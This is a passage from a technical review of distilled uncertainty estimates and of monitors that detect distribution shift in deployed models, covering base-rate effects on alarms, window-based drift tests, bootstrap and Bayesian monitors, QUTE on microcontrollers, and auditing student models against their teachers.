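To get $p_T$ without running the whole family, they also trained one more student on a different noisy version at every step. This makes the student converge on the family's average, as in Bayesian Dark Knowledge.

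Training the drafts on separate data cut the root-mean-square error against the family's epistemic uncertainty from 0.3266 for untrained drafts to 0.2036. Training six drafts on the same data from differently perturbed starting weights lowered it only to 0.3166. The researchers report that drafts without distinct data converge towards the large model's average, so their disagreement almost disappears.

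The gain in accuracy did little to make the score more useful for detection. An AUROC depends only on ranks, and training raised the rank correlation with the family's uncertainty only from 0.878 to 0.917. When the researchers used the score to find wrong answers, the trained drafts reached an AUROC of 78.39% and the untrained ones 78.53%. A method that perturbs the large model itself reached 78.23%. Training did improve calibration after a logistic regression converted the scores into probabilities.

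The reduction in computation is also smaller than it first appears. Six draft models with 3 billion weights each, plus one pass of the large model, require 26 billion weight evaluations per token, compared with 24 billion for three passes of the large model. With drafts of 1 billion weights, the total is 14 billion, and the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 77.81%.

None of this shows that the drafts detect OOD inputs. The experiments used GSM8K for both training and testing, so they never compared the score on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Nobody measured how well the family of noisy models, which the drafts imitate, detects unfamiliar questions either. The family's disagreement depends on how much noise the researchers injected, and random noise around one solution need not produce more disagreement on an unfamiliar topic. Small drafts might also disagree with the large model on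 rare topics because they store less knowledge. That could make the score better at detecting such topics than the uncertainty it is supposed to track, or it could cause false alarms on questions that are hard for a small model but easy for a large one.

### What a single sampled answer passes on

Most distillation of language models is simpler than these methods. Developers collect one answer from the teacher for each question and train the student on it. The loss for a question is lowest when the student gives that answer all the probability, even if the teacher gives another answer 40% of the time.

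Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, studied how uncertainty passes from teacher to student, using GPT-2 as the teacher, the smaller DistilGPT2 as the student, and biomedical questions. They distinguish the variation in one student's answers from the variation between separately trained students. Ideally, the first would match the teacher's and the second would be zero. With single answers, the students' distributions were noticeably narrower than the teacher's. In another experiment, 20 students with the same starting weights and training answers varied slightly more than the teacher, a difference that Cui and Pei call negligible. The loss of spread thus seems to depend on the set-up.

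Small random changes to DistilGPT2's starting weights lowered its agreement with the teacher and clearly increased the variation between students. A threshold tuned for one student may therefore not suit another, even if both learned from the same teacher.

Cui and Pei recommend training on several answers per question, and on averages of teacher and student weighted toward whichever varies less. Using five answers raised the $R^2$ between the teacher's and the student's variability from 0.071 to between 0.138 and 0.152, depending on the method. Direct fine-tuning reached 0.151, so the best distilled student followed the teacher's uncertainty essentially no better than that baseline. These are small models from 2019, and larger ones may behave differently.

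*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) reports that student language models often lose much of their accuracy on OOD data because they pick up accidental correlations in the distillation set. Its remedy is to give more weight to examples on which the teacher's predictions stay stable across environments. The paper concerns accuracy rather than uncertainty, but a student that relies on an accidental cue could be confidently wrong when that cue appears in an unfamiliar context.

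### Agents

Language models increasingly act as agents that plan, call software tools and work through many steps. An agent's earlier actions determine its later inputs, so a small error can lead it into situations absent from its training. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed this field in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, drawing on 120 core papers.

One study of language-model agents shows that good calibration at each step does not imply good calibration for the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and is right 90% of the time at each. If the errors are independent, it completes all ten correctly 35% of the time. If the errors always occur together, it does so 90% of the time. The per-step confidence is the same in both cases. In the study's experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used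 only the step number, and pooling all steps hid overconfidence late in a task.

Distillation adds a problem that Lin and colleagues call the calibration-transfer gap. When an estimator that predicts an agent's success from its history is calibrated on a large teacher, the gap is the estimator's worst miscalibration on histories that the student produces. If the teacher recovers 80% of the time after a certain error message and the smaller student 50%, an estimator fitted to the teacher is 30 points too optimistic about the student, even if the two agents have identical histories. The student also makes mistakes that the teacher would not, so it reaches histories on which nobody calibrated the estimator, and these errors accumulate over a long task.

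Training the student on histories it generates itself might reduce the gap, but Lin and colleagues found no test of this. They conclude that the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents is largely untested. None of the papers in their core set measures calibration for whole-task success on histories that a student produced.

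## Monitoring deployed models for distribution shift

A monitor can flag a single input or warn that the whole stream of inputs has changed. Both uses can rely on the same uncertainty score, but the rarity of unfamiliar inputs limits them in different ways.

### Alarms on single inputs

Suppose a service receives one million inputs a day, 0.1% of them out-of-distribution, and its detector catches 80% of those at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Every day it correctly flags 800 of the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, but it also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 familiar ones, so only about 1.6% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs is OOD, and the detector flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the familiar ones, the share of alarms that are right is

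$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

This problem does not show up in benchmarks because they contain far more OOD inputs. When researchers test a CIFAR-10 model on house numbers, 72% of the images are OOD, and 98% of the same detector's alarms would be right. The example also assumes a good detector. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal curves of equal width, catching 80% of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5% corresponds to an AUROC of 96%, which most students did not reach on the image benchmarks. The softmax confidence that Li and colleagues tested caught only about a third of the OOD images at that false-alarm rate, so 0.7% of its alarms would be right in the example.

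A stricter threshold improves the alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. With the same two normal curves, the daily figures are:

| False-alarm rate | OOD inputs caught (of 1,000) | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 564 | 9,990 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 273 | 999 | 21% |
| 0.012% | 116 | 116 | 50% |

An operator who wants half of the alarms to be correct must therefore miss 88% of the unfamiliar inputs. Results with real scores may be worse, because they depend on the few familiar inputs with the highest uncertainty. Students may be least reliable at high uncertainty, since Holder and Shafique's segmentation student rarely output extreme values on unfamiliar images.

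Strict thresholds are also hard to set. Operators usually have no sample of future unfamiliar inputs, so they choose the threshold using held-out familiar data. With 10,000 held-out inputs, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to the ten highest scores. That count varies by about three from sample to sample, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%, or 400 to 1,600 false alarms a day. The held-out inputs should not come from the transfer set, because the student learned the teacher's uncertainty on those inputs directly and may give different scores on fresh ones.

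How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends 30 seconds on each of the 50,750 alarms a day, reviewing them takes 423 hours. Re-examining them with a teacher of ten networks takes about 507,500 network runs, compared with ten million for running the teacher on every input. A student can therefore be useful as a first filter even at a false-alarm rate that would overwhelm human reviewers. But only 1.6% of the inputs that reach the teacher are OOD, and the rest are the in-distribution inputs with the highest student uncertainty scores, so the teacher's score has to be much better than the student's for this to help.

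### Changes in the whole stream

A change that affects many inputs is easier to detect, because averaging cancels much of the variation between them. If single scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent scores has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If a share $q$ of the inputs shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, the average moves by $q\delta\sigma$. It has moved by three standard errors when

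$$n = \left(\frac{3}{q\,\delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes nine inputs if every input shifts, 225 if 20% do, 3,600 if 5% do and 90,000 if 1% do.

Three standard errors is a fairly weak requirement for detection. If the alarm threshold is also three standard errors, a window of 3,600 inputs gives only an even chance of detecting the shift, and a 90% chance requires about 7,300 inputs. A stream of one million inputs a day contains 278 windows of 3,600, and each has a 0.135% probability of triggering an alarm by chance, so a false alarm occurs about every three days.

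Counting the inputs above a strict threshold detects rare, strongly unfamiliar inputs faster than tracking the average. In the example with 0.1% OOD inputs, the two normal curves lie 2.49 standard deviations apart, so the average would take about 1.5 million inputs to move by three standard errors. If 0.1% of familiar inputs and 27% of OOD inputs exceed the threshold, the OOD inputs raise the count by three standard errors after about 120,000 inputs, or three hours. A detector can therefore be used to detect a change the same day even if most of its individual alarms are wrong. This works only if the OOD inputs are new, because any that were always present are already part of the normal count.

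Operators also need reference data for comparison. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, distinguish a fixed reference window from one that slides forward with the stream. If the average score rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day and each window holds 3,600 inputs, a comparison with a sliding window misses the change because neighbouring windows never differ noticeably. After 30 days, though, the average is 0.3 standard deviations, or 18 standard errors, above a fixed reference.

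*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) presents a test that checks a window of inputs against ten uncertainty thresholds, instead of using the average or one strict threshold. The test scores each input by the entropy of a single network's prediction. The thresholds are set on familiar images so that about 90% pass the loosest and 10% pass the strictest. For each threshold, a statistical bound gives the smallest plausible share of familiar inputs that pass, and the test adds up how far a new window falls short of the ten bounds. On 1,000 images of unknown classes, there was no shortfall at the threshold that 90% of familiar images pass, and the largest shortfall was near the threshold that 40% pass. The network made fewer confident predictions on the unfamiliar images, so counting only the most uncertain inputs would have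 missed the change.

They tested windows of ImageNet images against windows with noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and new classes. The table shows, for one ResNet-50, how well each method separated shifted from unshifted windows, as an AUROC in percent:

| Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage test with ten thresholds | 78 | 88 | 95 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on class probabilities | 61 | 73 | 87 |
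| Comparison of average entropy | 64 | 73 | 74 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Even with 1,000 inputs, comparing average entropies reached only 90%, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was near 100%. Averaging can thus make a good single-input score less effective. Window size mattered just as much. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the coverage test missed 84% of shifted windows with ten inputs and 17% with 50.

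The coverage test also needs little computation because it stores only the thresholds and bounds. With a reference set of one million images, it took 0.0005 seconds per window, compared with 95 seconds for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. But its built-in significance level may not hold for small windows, because the bounds apply to the true share of familiar inputs that pass a threshold, and the share in a small window varies by chance. If 40% of familiar inputs pass a threshold, 38% of unshifted windows of ten inputs will have three or fewer that pass. An operator should therefore set the alarm level using many windows of familiar data. The test could use a student's epistemic uncertainty instead of entropy, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not test a distilled score.

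### Harmless and harmful shifts

Many shifts do not affect a model's accuracy. Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, give the example of a feature that contains only random noise. If its distribution changes, a test on the inputs raises an alarm, and the operator may retrain the model unnecessarily. They therefore look for a score that tracks the model's error when true labels are unavailable.

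Their method trains many models on resampled data and uses the spread of the models' predictions to build a prediction interval for each input. The interval also allows for noise and bias, but by the same amount for every input, so changes in its width come from disagreement among the models, much like epistemic uncertainty in an ensemble.

Mougan and Nielsen tested the bootstrap monitor on eight regression data sets. They sorted each set by one feature, trained on the middle third and moved a window of 50 inputs across the whole range. They then standardised each monitor's signal and the model's true error and measured the average gap between them. The bootstrap had a smaller gap than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for five of six model types, including linear regression (0.71 against 0.81) and neural networks (0.68 against 0.72). The difference for neural networks is much smaller than the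 bootstrap's spread across data sets (0.38). The bootstrap did clearly worse for random forests (0.74 against 0.50).

Mougan and Nielsen also trained a second model to predict the bootstrapped uncertainty from the input features, a form of distillation. They used it to explain the uncertainty, not to raise alarms. On house prices, they shifted the living area, the basement area and a column of random noise by five standard deviations. The statistical tests flagged all three. The second model predicted the uncertainty of a neural network well ($R^2$ of 0.94 on held-out data), and an analysis of its features identified the two areas, but not the noise, as sources of the uncertainty. An operator could use such a model to find the cause of an alarm.

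*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method that samples networks from an approximate posterior. It trains a network with a Bayesian last layer, which gives each input a distribution over logits. The monitor repeatedly samples labels for a batch of inputs from that distribution and counts how often they differ from the model's predictions. The batch's score is the highest disagreement rate among the samples. Repeating this on many batches of familiar data gives the alarm threshold.

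Suppose three samples disagree with the model on 4, 6 and 9 of 50 inputs. The batch's score is the highest disagreement rate, 9/50 or 18%. If 90% of the familiar batches scored below 14%, the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor doesn't need the training data after deployment, which matters when privacy rules restrict access to patient records.

The score combines disagreement between the sampled networks with the uncertainty in each network's prediction. If every network gives the probabilities (0.6, 0.4), the networks agree perfectly, but sampled labels still differ from the prediction 40% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues added label sampling because networks that differed only in their last layer mostly agreed. A student that predicts a distribution over logits could produce the same score, but they did not test one.

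They measured how often each monitor detected a known harmful shift from a single batch, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%:

| Monitor | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 20 / 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 / 20 / 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer | 40% / 45% / 74% | 89% / 93% / 99% |
| Deep ensemble | 33% / 52% / 68% | 14% / 26% / 82% |
| Detectron | 37% / 54% / 83% | 97% / 100% / 96% |
| Tests on class probabilities | 7% / 5% / 12% | 16% / 38% / 87% |

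CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and Camelyon17 is the set of hospital slides on which Wang and colleagues tested their credal student. Detectron, an earlier method, fine-tunes networks to disagree on the new batch, which requires access to the training data and more computation. The Bayesian monitor performed nearly as well as Detectron on images but was erratic on a set of heart-disease records. With 50 patients, it detected 69% of the shifts, with a standard deviation of 33 points over ten runs. A false-alarm rate of 10% is also high for a busy service, because one million inputs a day would make 20,000 batches of 50 and produce 2,000 false alarms.

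The hospital test was the most realistic. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict whether patients in general internal medicine would die within 14 days, then ran it on each later half-year. Accuracy barely fell, and the monitor raised few alarms, fewer than other methods did. In another test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with growing numbers of patients from other age groups. Accuracy fell considerably, and every monitor detected the change. Both tests used past records, so they did not show how staff would respond to the alarms.

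A monitor that uses only the inputs can't detect every harmful change. Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate among patients whose records look the same as before. A model that predicts mortality becomes wrong, but its inputs stay the same, and so does every score computed from them, including distilled uncertainty. Operators still need some true labels to detect this kind of change.

*Engineering Uncertainty Representations to Monitor Distribution Shifts* (Bonnier and Bosch, 2022) addresses the problem that labels can take months or years to arrive. The method compares the prediction at a point with the predictions around it. It also uses conformal prediction, which outputs sets of labels that contain the true one at a chosen rate, and a decision tree that shows where the model is uncertain. Bonnier and Bosch tested the method on synthetic shifts and do not describe distillation.

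### QUTE and very small devices

Microcontrollers often run in remote places where nobody labels their inputs, and many can't store an ensemble. In *QUTE*, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) designed a monitor for these devices that draws on early exits, which are small classifiers attached partway through a network. They had found that smaller networks are less overconfident on corrupted images. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, average confidence fell by 30% for a network with one stack of layers but only 11% for one with four. Early exits behave somewhat like smaller networks, but keeping them takes a lot of memory.

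QUTE uses the early exits only in training. It adds several small classification heads at the end of the network and pairs each with an early exit at a different depth. Before every batch, the training algorithm copies the weights of one layer from each exit into its paired head, then trains the whole network with those weights in place. For the last 10% of training, it freezes the main network so that the heads can become more different from each other. The developers then delete the exits and keep the heads, and the model averages the heads' outputs to make its prediction.

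Ghanathe and Wilton call this distillation, but unlike methods that train a student to match an ensemble, QUTE has no separate teacher and no loss that compares two sets of outputs. The variety among its heads comes from layers at different depths of one network, so the heads don't represent independently trained solutions.

The main test was detecting drops in accuracy on corrupted data, such as blurred or noisy images. The monitor tracks average confidence over the last 100 predictions and raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. A true drop means that accuracy over those 100 predictions is at least three standard deviations below its normal average. If a model is normally right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the standard deviation is three percentage points, so a drop means an accuracy of 81% or less.

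The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting accuracy drops, which summarises what share of alarms are right and what share of drops the monitor catches. The other columns give the AUROC for separating correctly classified familiar inputs from OOD ones. All figures are in percent.

| Method | Accuracy drops: digits / speech | OOD: clothing against digits | OOD: unknown spoken words | OOD: house numbers against CIFAR-10 |
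|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 54 / 52 | 7 | 90 | 88 |
| Deep ensemble | 55 / 57 | 78 | 91 | 92 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 63 / 58 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Hydra, distilled from an ensemble | 53 / 51 | 71 | 90 | 90 |
| QUTE | 63 / 61 | 84 | 91 | 91 |

Hydra, the only model in this comparison distilled from an ensemble, was no better than a single network at detecting accuracy drops. Distillation did help greatly with images of clothing, on which the small single network was more confident than on digits. The comparison is a fair test of what fits on such a device, but it is somewhat unfair to Hydra, because Ghanathe and Wilton gave it QUTE's tiny heads, while Tran and colleagues had used a whole block of layers for each head. On CIFAR-10, this small Hydra also classified ordinary images less well than the single network.

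Ghanathe and Wilton compared QUTE with two ensembles for size and speed on two boards. On the larger board, with 512 kilobytes of working memory, QUTE had 31% lower latency than an early-exit ensemble and 47% lower latency than a deep ensemble. On the smaller, with 64 kilobytes of working memory and 256 kilobytes of storage, the CIFAR-10 versions of both ensembles were too large, the deep ensemble by only 1.9 kilobytes. The detection figures come from standard benchmark data, not from sensors in the field.

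QUTE suits sudden, widespread changes such as a fogged lens. An average over 100 inputs moves by three standard errors only if at least 30% of them shift by one standard deviation. QUTE also needed extra layers with larger networks, and Ghanathe and Wilton recommend considering specialised OOD detectors for large models.

### Students that drift from their teachers

Developers usually check how well a student copies its teacher on held-out familiar data, but the student may copy badly on unfamiliar inputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) uses two measures of how closely the student matches the teacher. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both choose the same label. The average KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's also takes the other classes into account.

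Even on held-out data, agreement between student and teacher was often poor. A small digit-recognition network agreed with its teacher over 99% of the time when it had enough transfer data. Agreement was much lower for a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, even when teacher and student had the same architecture. Using a larger student made little difference. Stanton and colleagues saw the same pattern with other image networks, on ImageNet and on film reviews. They attribute much of the gap to training, because the students often didn't match the teacher even on the inputs used for distillation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that test agreement was always below 100%.

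High agreement can also be misleading. Two networks that are each right on 95% of the inputs must agree on at least 90%, even if neither learned anything from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore recommend distilling another student from an independently trained teacher as a control. If that student agrees with the original teacher just as often, the first student's agreement comes from general accuracy rather than copying.

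Average agreement on live data can hide a serious failure. Suppose teacher and student agree on 98% of familiar inputs but on only 60% of inputs of a new kind. If 5% of the traffic is of the new kind, overall agreement is still 96.1%, and agreement on the held-out set stays at 98% because that set hasn't changed. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes a related failure near familiar inputs. It defines an adversarial disagreement example as an input on which teacher and student agree until a small perturbation makes them disagree. It also shows a perturbed digit that both networks classify as a 3 with very different confidence.

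A distilled student can lose the teacher's uncertainty even when its predictions match the teacher's exactly. Suppose the teacher's two members output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.21, 0.79), so their average is (0.6, 0.4) and their mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is 0.388. A Dirichlet student that outputs Dir(60, 40) has the same average, so its label agrees with the teacher's and the KL divergence between their predictions is zero. But its mutual information is about 0.005. A developer who checks only agreement and KL divergence would miss that the student has lost almost all of the signal that the monitor uses.

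As the synthetic weather worsened, the uncertainty estimates of Landgraf and colleagues' student model drifted too low, but no study found so far has measured such drift on the inputs of a deployed model. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the reliability of distillation under distribution shift as underexplored and benchmarks more than 30 methods on five data sets.

### Re-running the teacher on live inputs

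An operator can detect such drift directly by keeping the teacher and running it on a sample of live inputs. Rechecking a random 1% of one million daily inputs with a teacher of ten networks takes 100,000 extra network runs, a tenth as many as the student uses. The operator compares the two models on the sample by label agreement, KL divergence and the uncertainty score that triggers the alarms.

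A random sample is enough to detect widespread drift. If agreement falls from 98% to 96.1%, as in the example with 5% new traffic, the drop equals three standard errors after about 500 inputs. Comparing which inputs the student and teacher flag is also useful. Suppose each flags 500 of the 10,000 sampled inputs, with 400 in common at first. If the overlap falls to 300 over several weeks, fewer of the student's alarms match the teacher's, even though the number of alarms hasn't changed.

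Rare unfamiliar inputs are harder to audit. In the example with 0.1% OOD inputs, the student misses 200 of them a day and leaves 949,250 inputs unflagged in total, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged inputs contains about two of the missed ones. An operator can raise the chance of finding them by choosing part of the sample with a different kind of detector, such as one based on the density of the network's features. That sample doesn't represent the whole stream, so the operator still needs a random sample to estimate overall agreement.

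Cerqueira and colleagues tested a closely related method, STUDD, which uses distillation for a different purpose. They treat the deployed model as the teacher and train a student only to predict its labels on the training data. Both models run on every live input, and a standard drift test tracks how often the student gets the teacher's label wrong. The method relies on the student not generalising exactly as the teacher does, so that they disagree more often when the inputs change. It needs no true labels after deployment.

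The Page–Hinkley drift test adds up how far each error exceeds the running average plus a small tolerance. Suppose the student's normal error rate is 2%, the tolerance is one percentage point, and the error rate rises to 6%. At first, each input adds about 0.03 to the sum on average, so a threshold of 30 triggers an alarm after somewhat more than 1,000 inputs.

Cerqueira and colleagues report that STUDD detected drift competitively on 19 benchmark data streams and raised alarms more conservatively than other methods. The results support using disagreement as a signal, but STUDD compares predicted labels rather than uncertainty. An operator could apply the same test to an audit sample by running the compute-heavy teacher on only 1% of the inputs. At that rate, 1,000 audited inputs require 100,000 live ones, or about two and a half hours of traffic.

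An audit shows only whether the student still matches the teacher, and a student that does will repeat the teacher's confident mistakes. The operator therefore also needs people to label a small part of the sample. Auditing is harder on microcontrollers, which can't hold the teacher and would have to send inputs to a larger computer.

### Evidence from systems in use

Of these monitors, only the Hydra baseline in Ghanathe and Wilton's comparison raises alarms using an uncertainty score that a student learned from an ensemble or a posterior.

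| Monitor | What triggers the alarm | Use of distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Shalom and colleagues | Entropy of one network over a window | None |
| Mougan and Nielsen | Width of bootstrapped prediction intervals | Only in a second model that explains the uncertainty |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Disagreement among samples from a Bayesian last layer | None |
| Bonnier and Bosch | Predictions around a point and conformal sets | None described |
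| Ghanathe and Wilton | Average confidence of several heads | Weights copied from the network's own early exits |
| Cerqueira and colleagues | Student's errors in predicting the deployed model's labels | A student of one model, without uncertainty |

A limited search of research papers found no published record of a distilled uncertainty monitor in deployment. The search did not cover news or company reports, and companies may have run such monitors without publishing the results. The closest evidence is the hospital study, which used real patient records but no distilled student model, and QUTE, which ran on real microcontrollers, though its detection results came from benchmarks.

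A useful record of a deployed monitor would include the number of alarms per day, the share that people confirmed, and the delay between a shift and its detection. It would also include a random sample of unflagged inputs, because a list of alarms can't show what the monitor missed. Computing an ordinary network's softmax score on the same traffic would take little extra computation and would show whether distillation improved the alarms.
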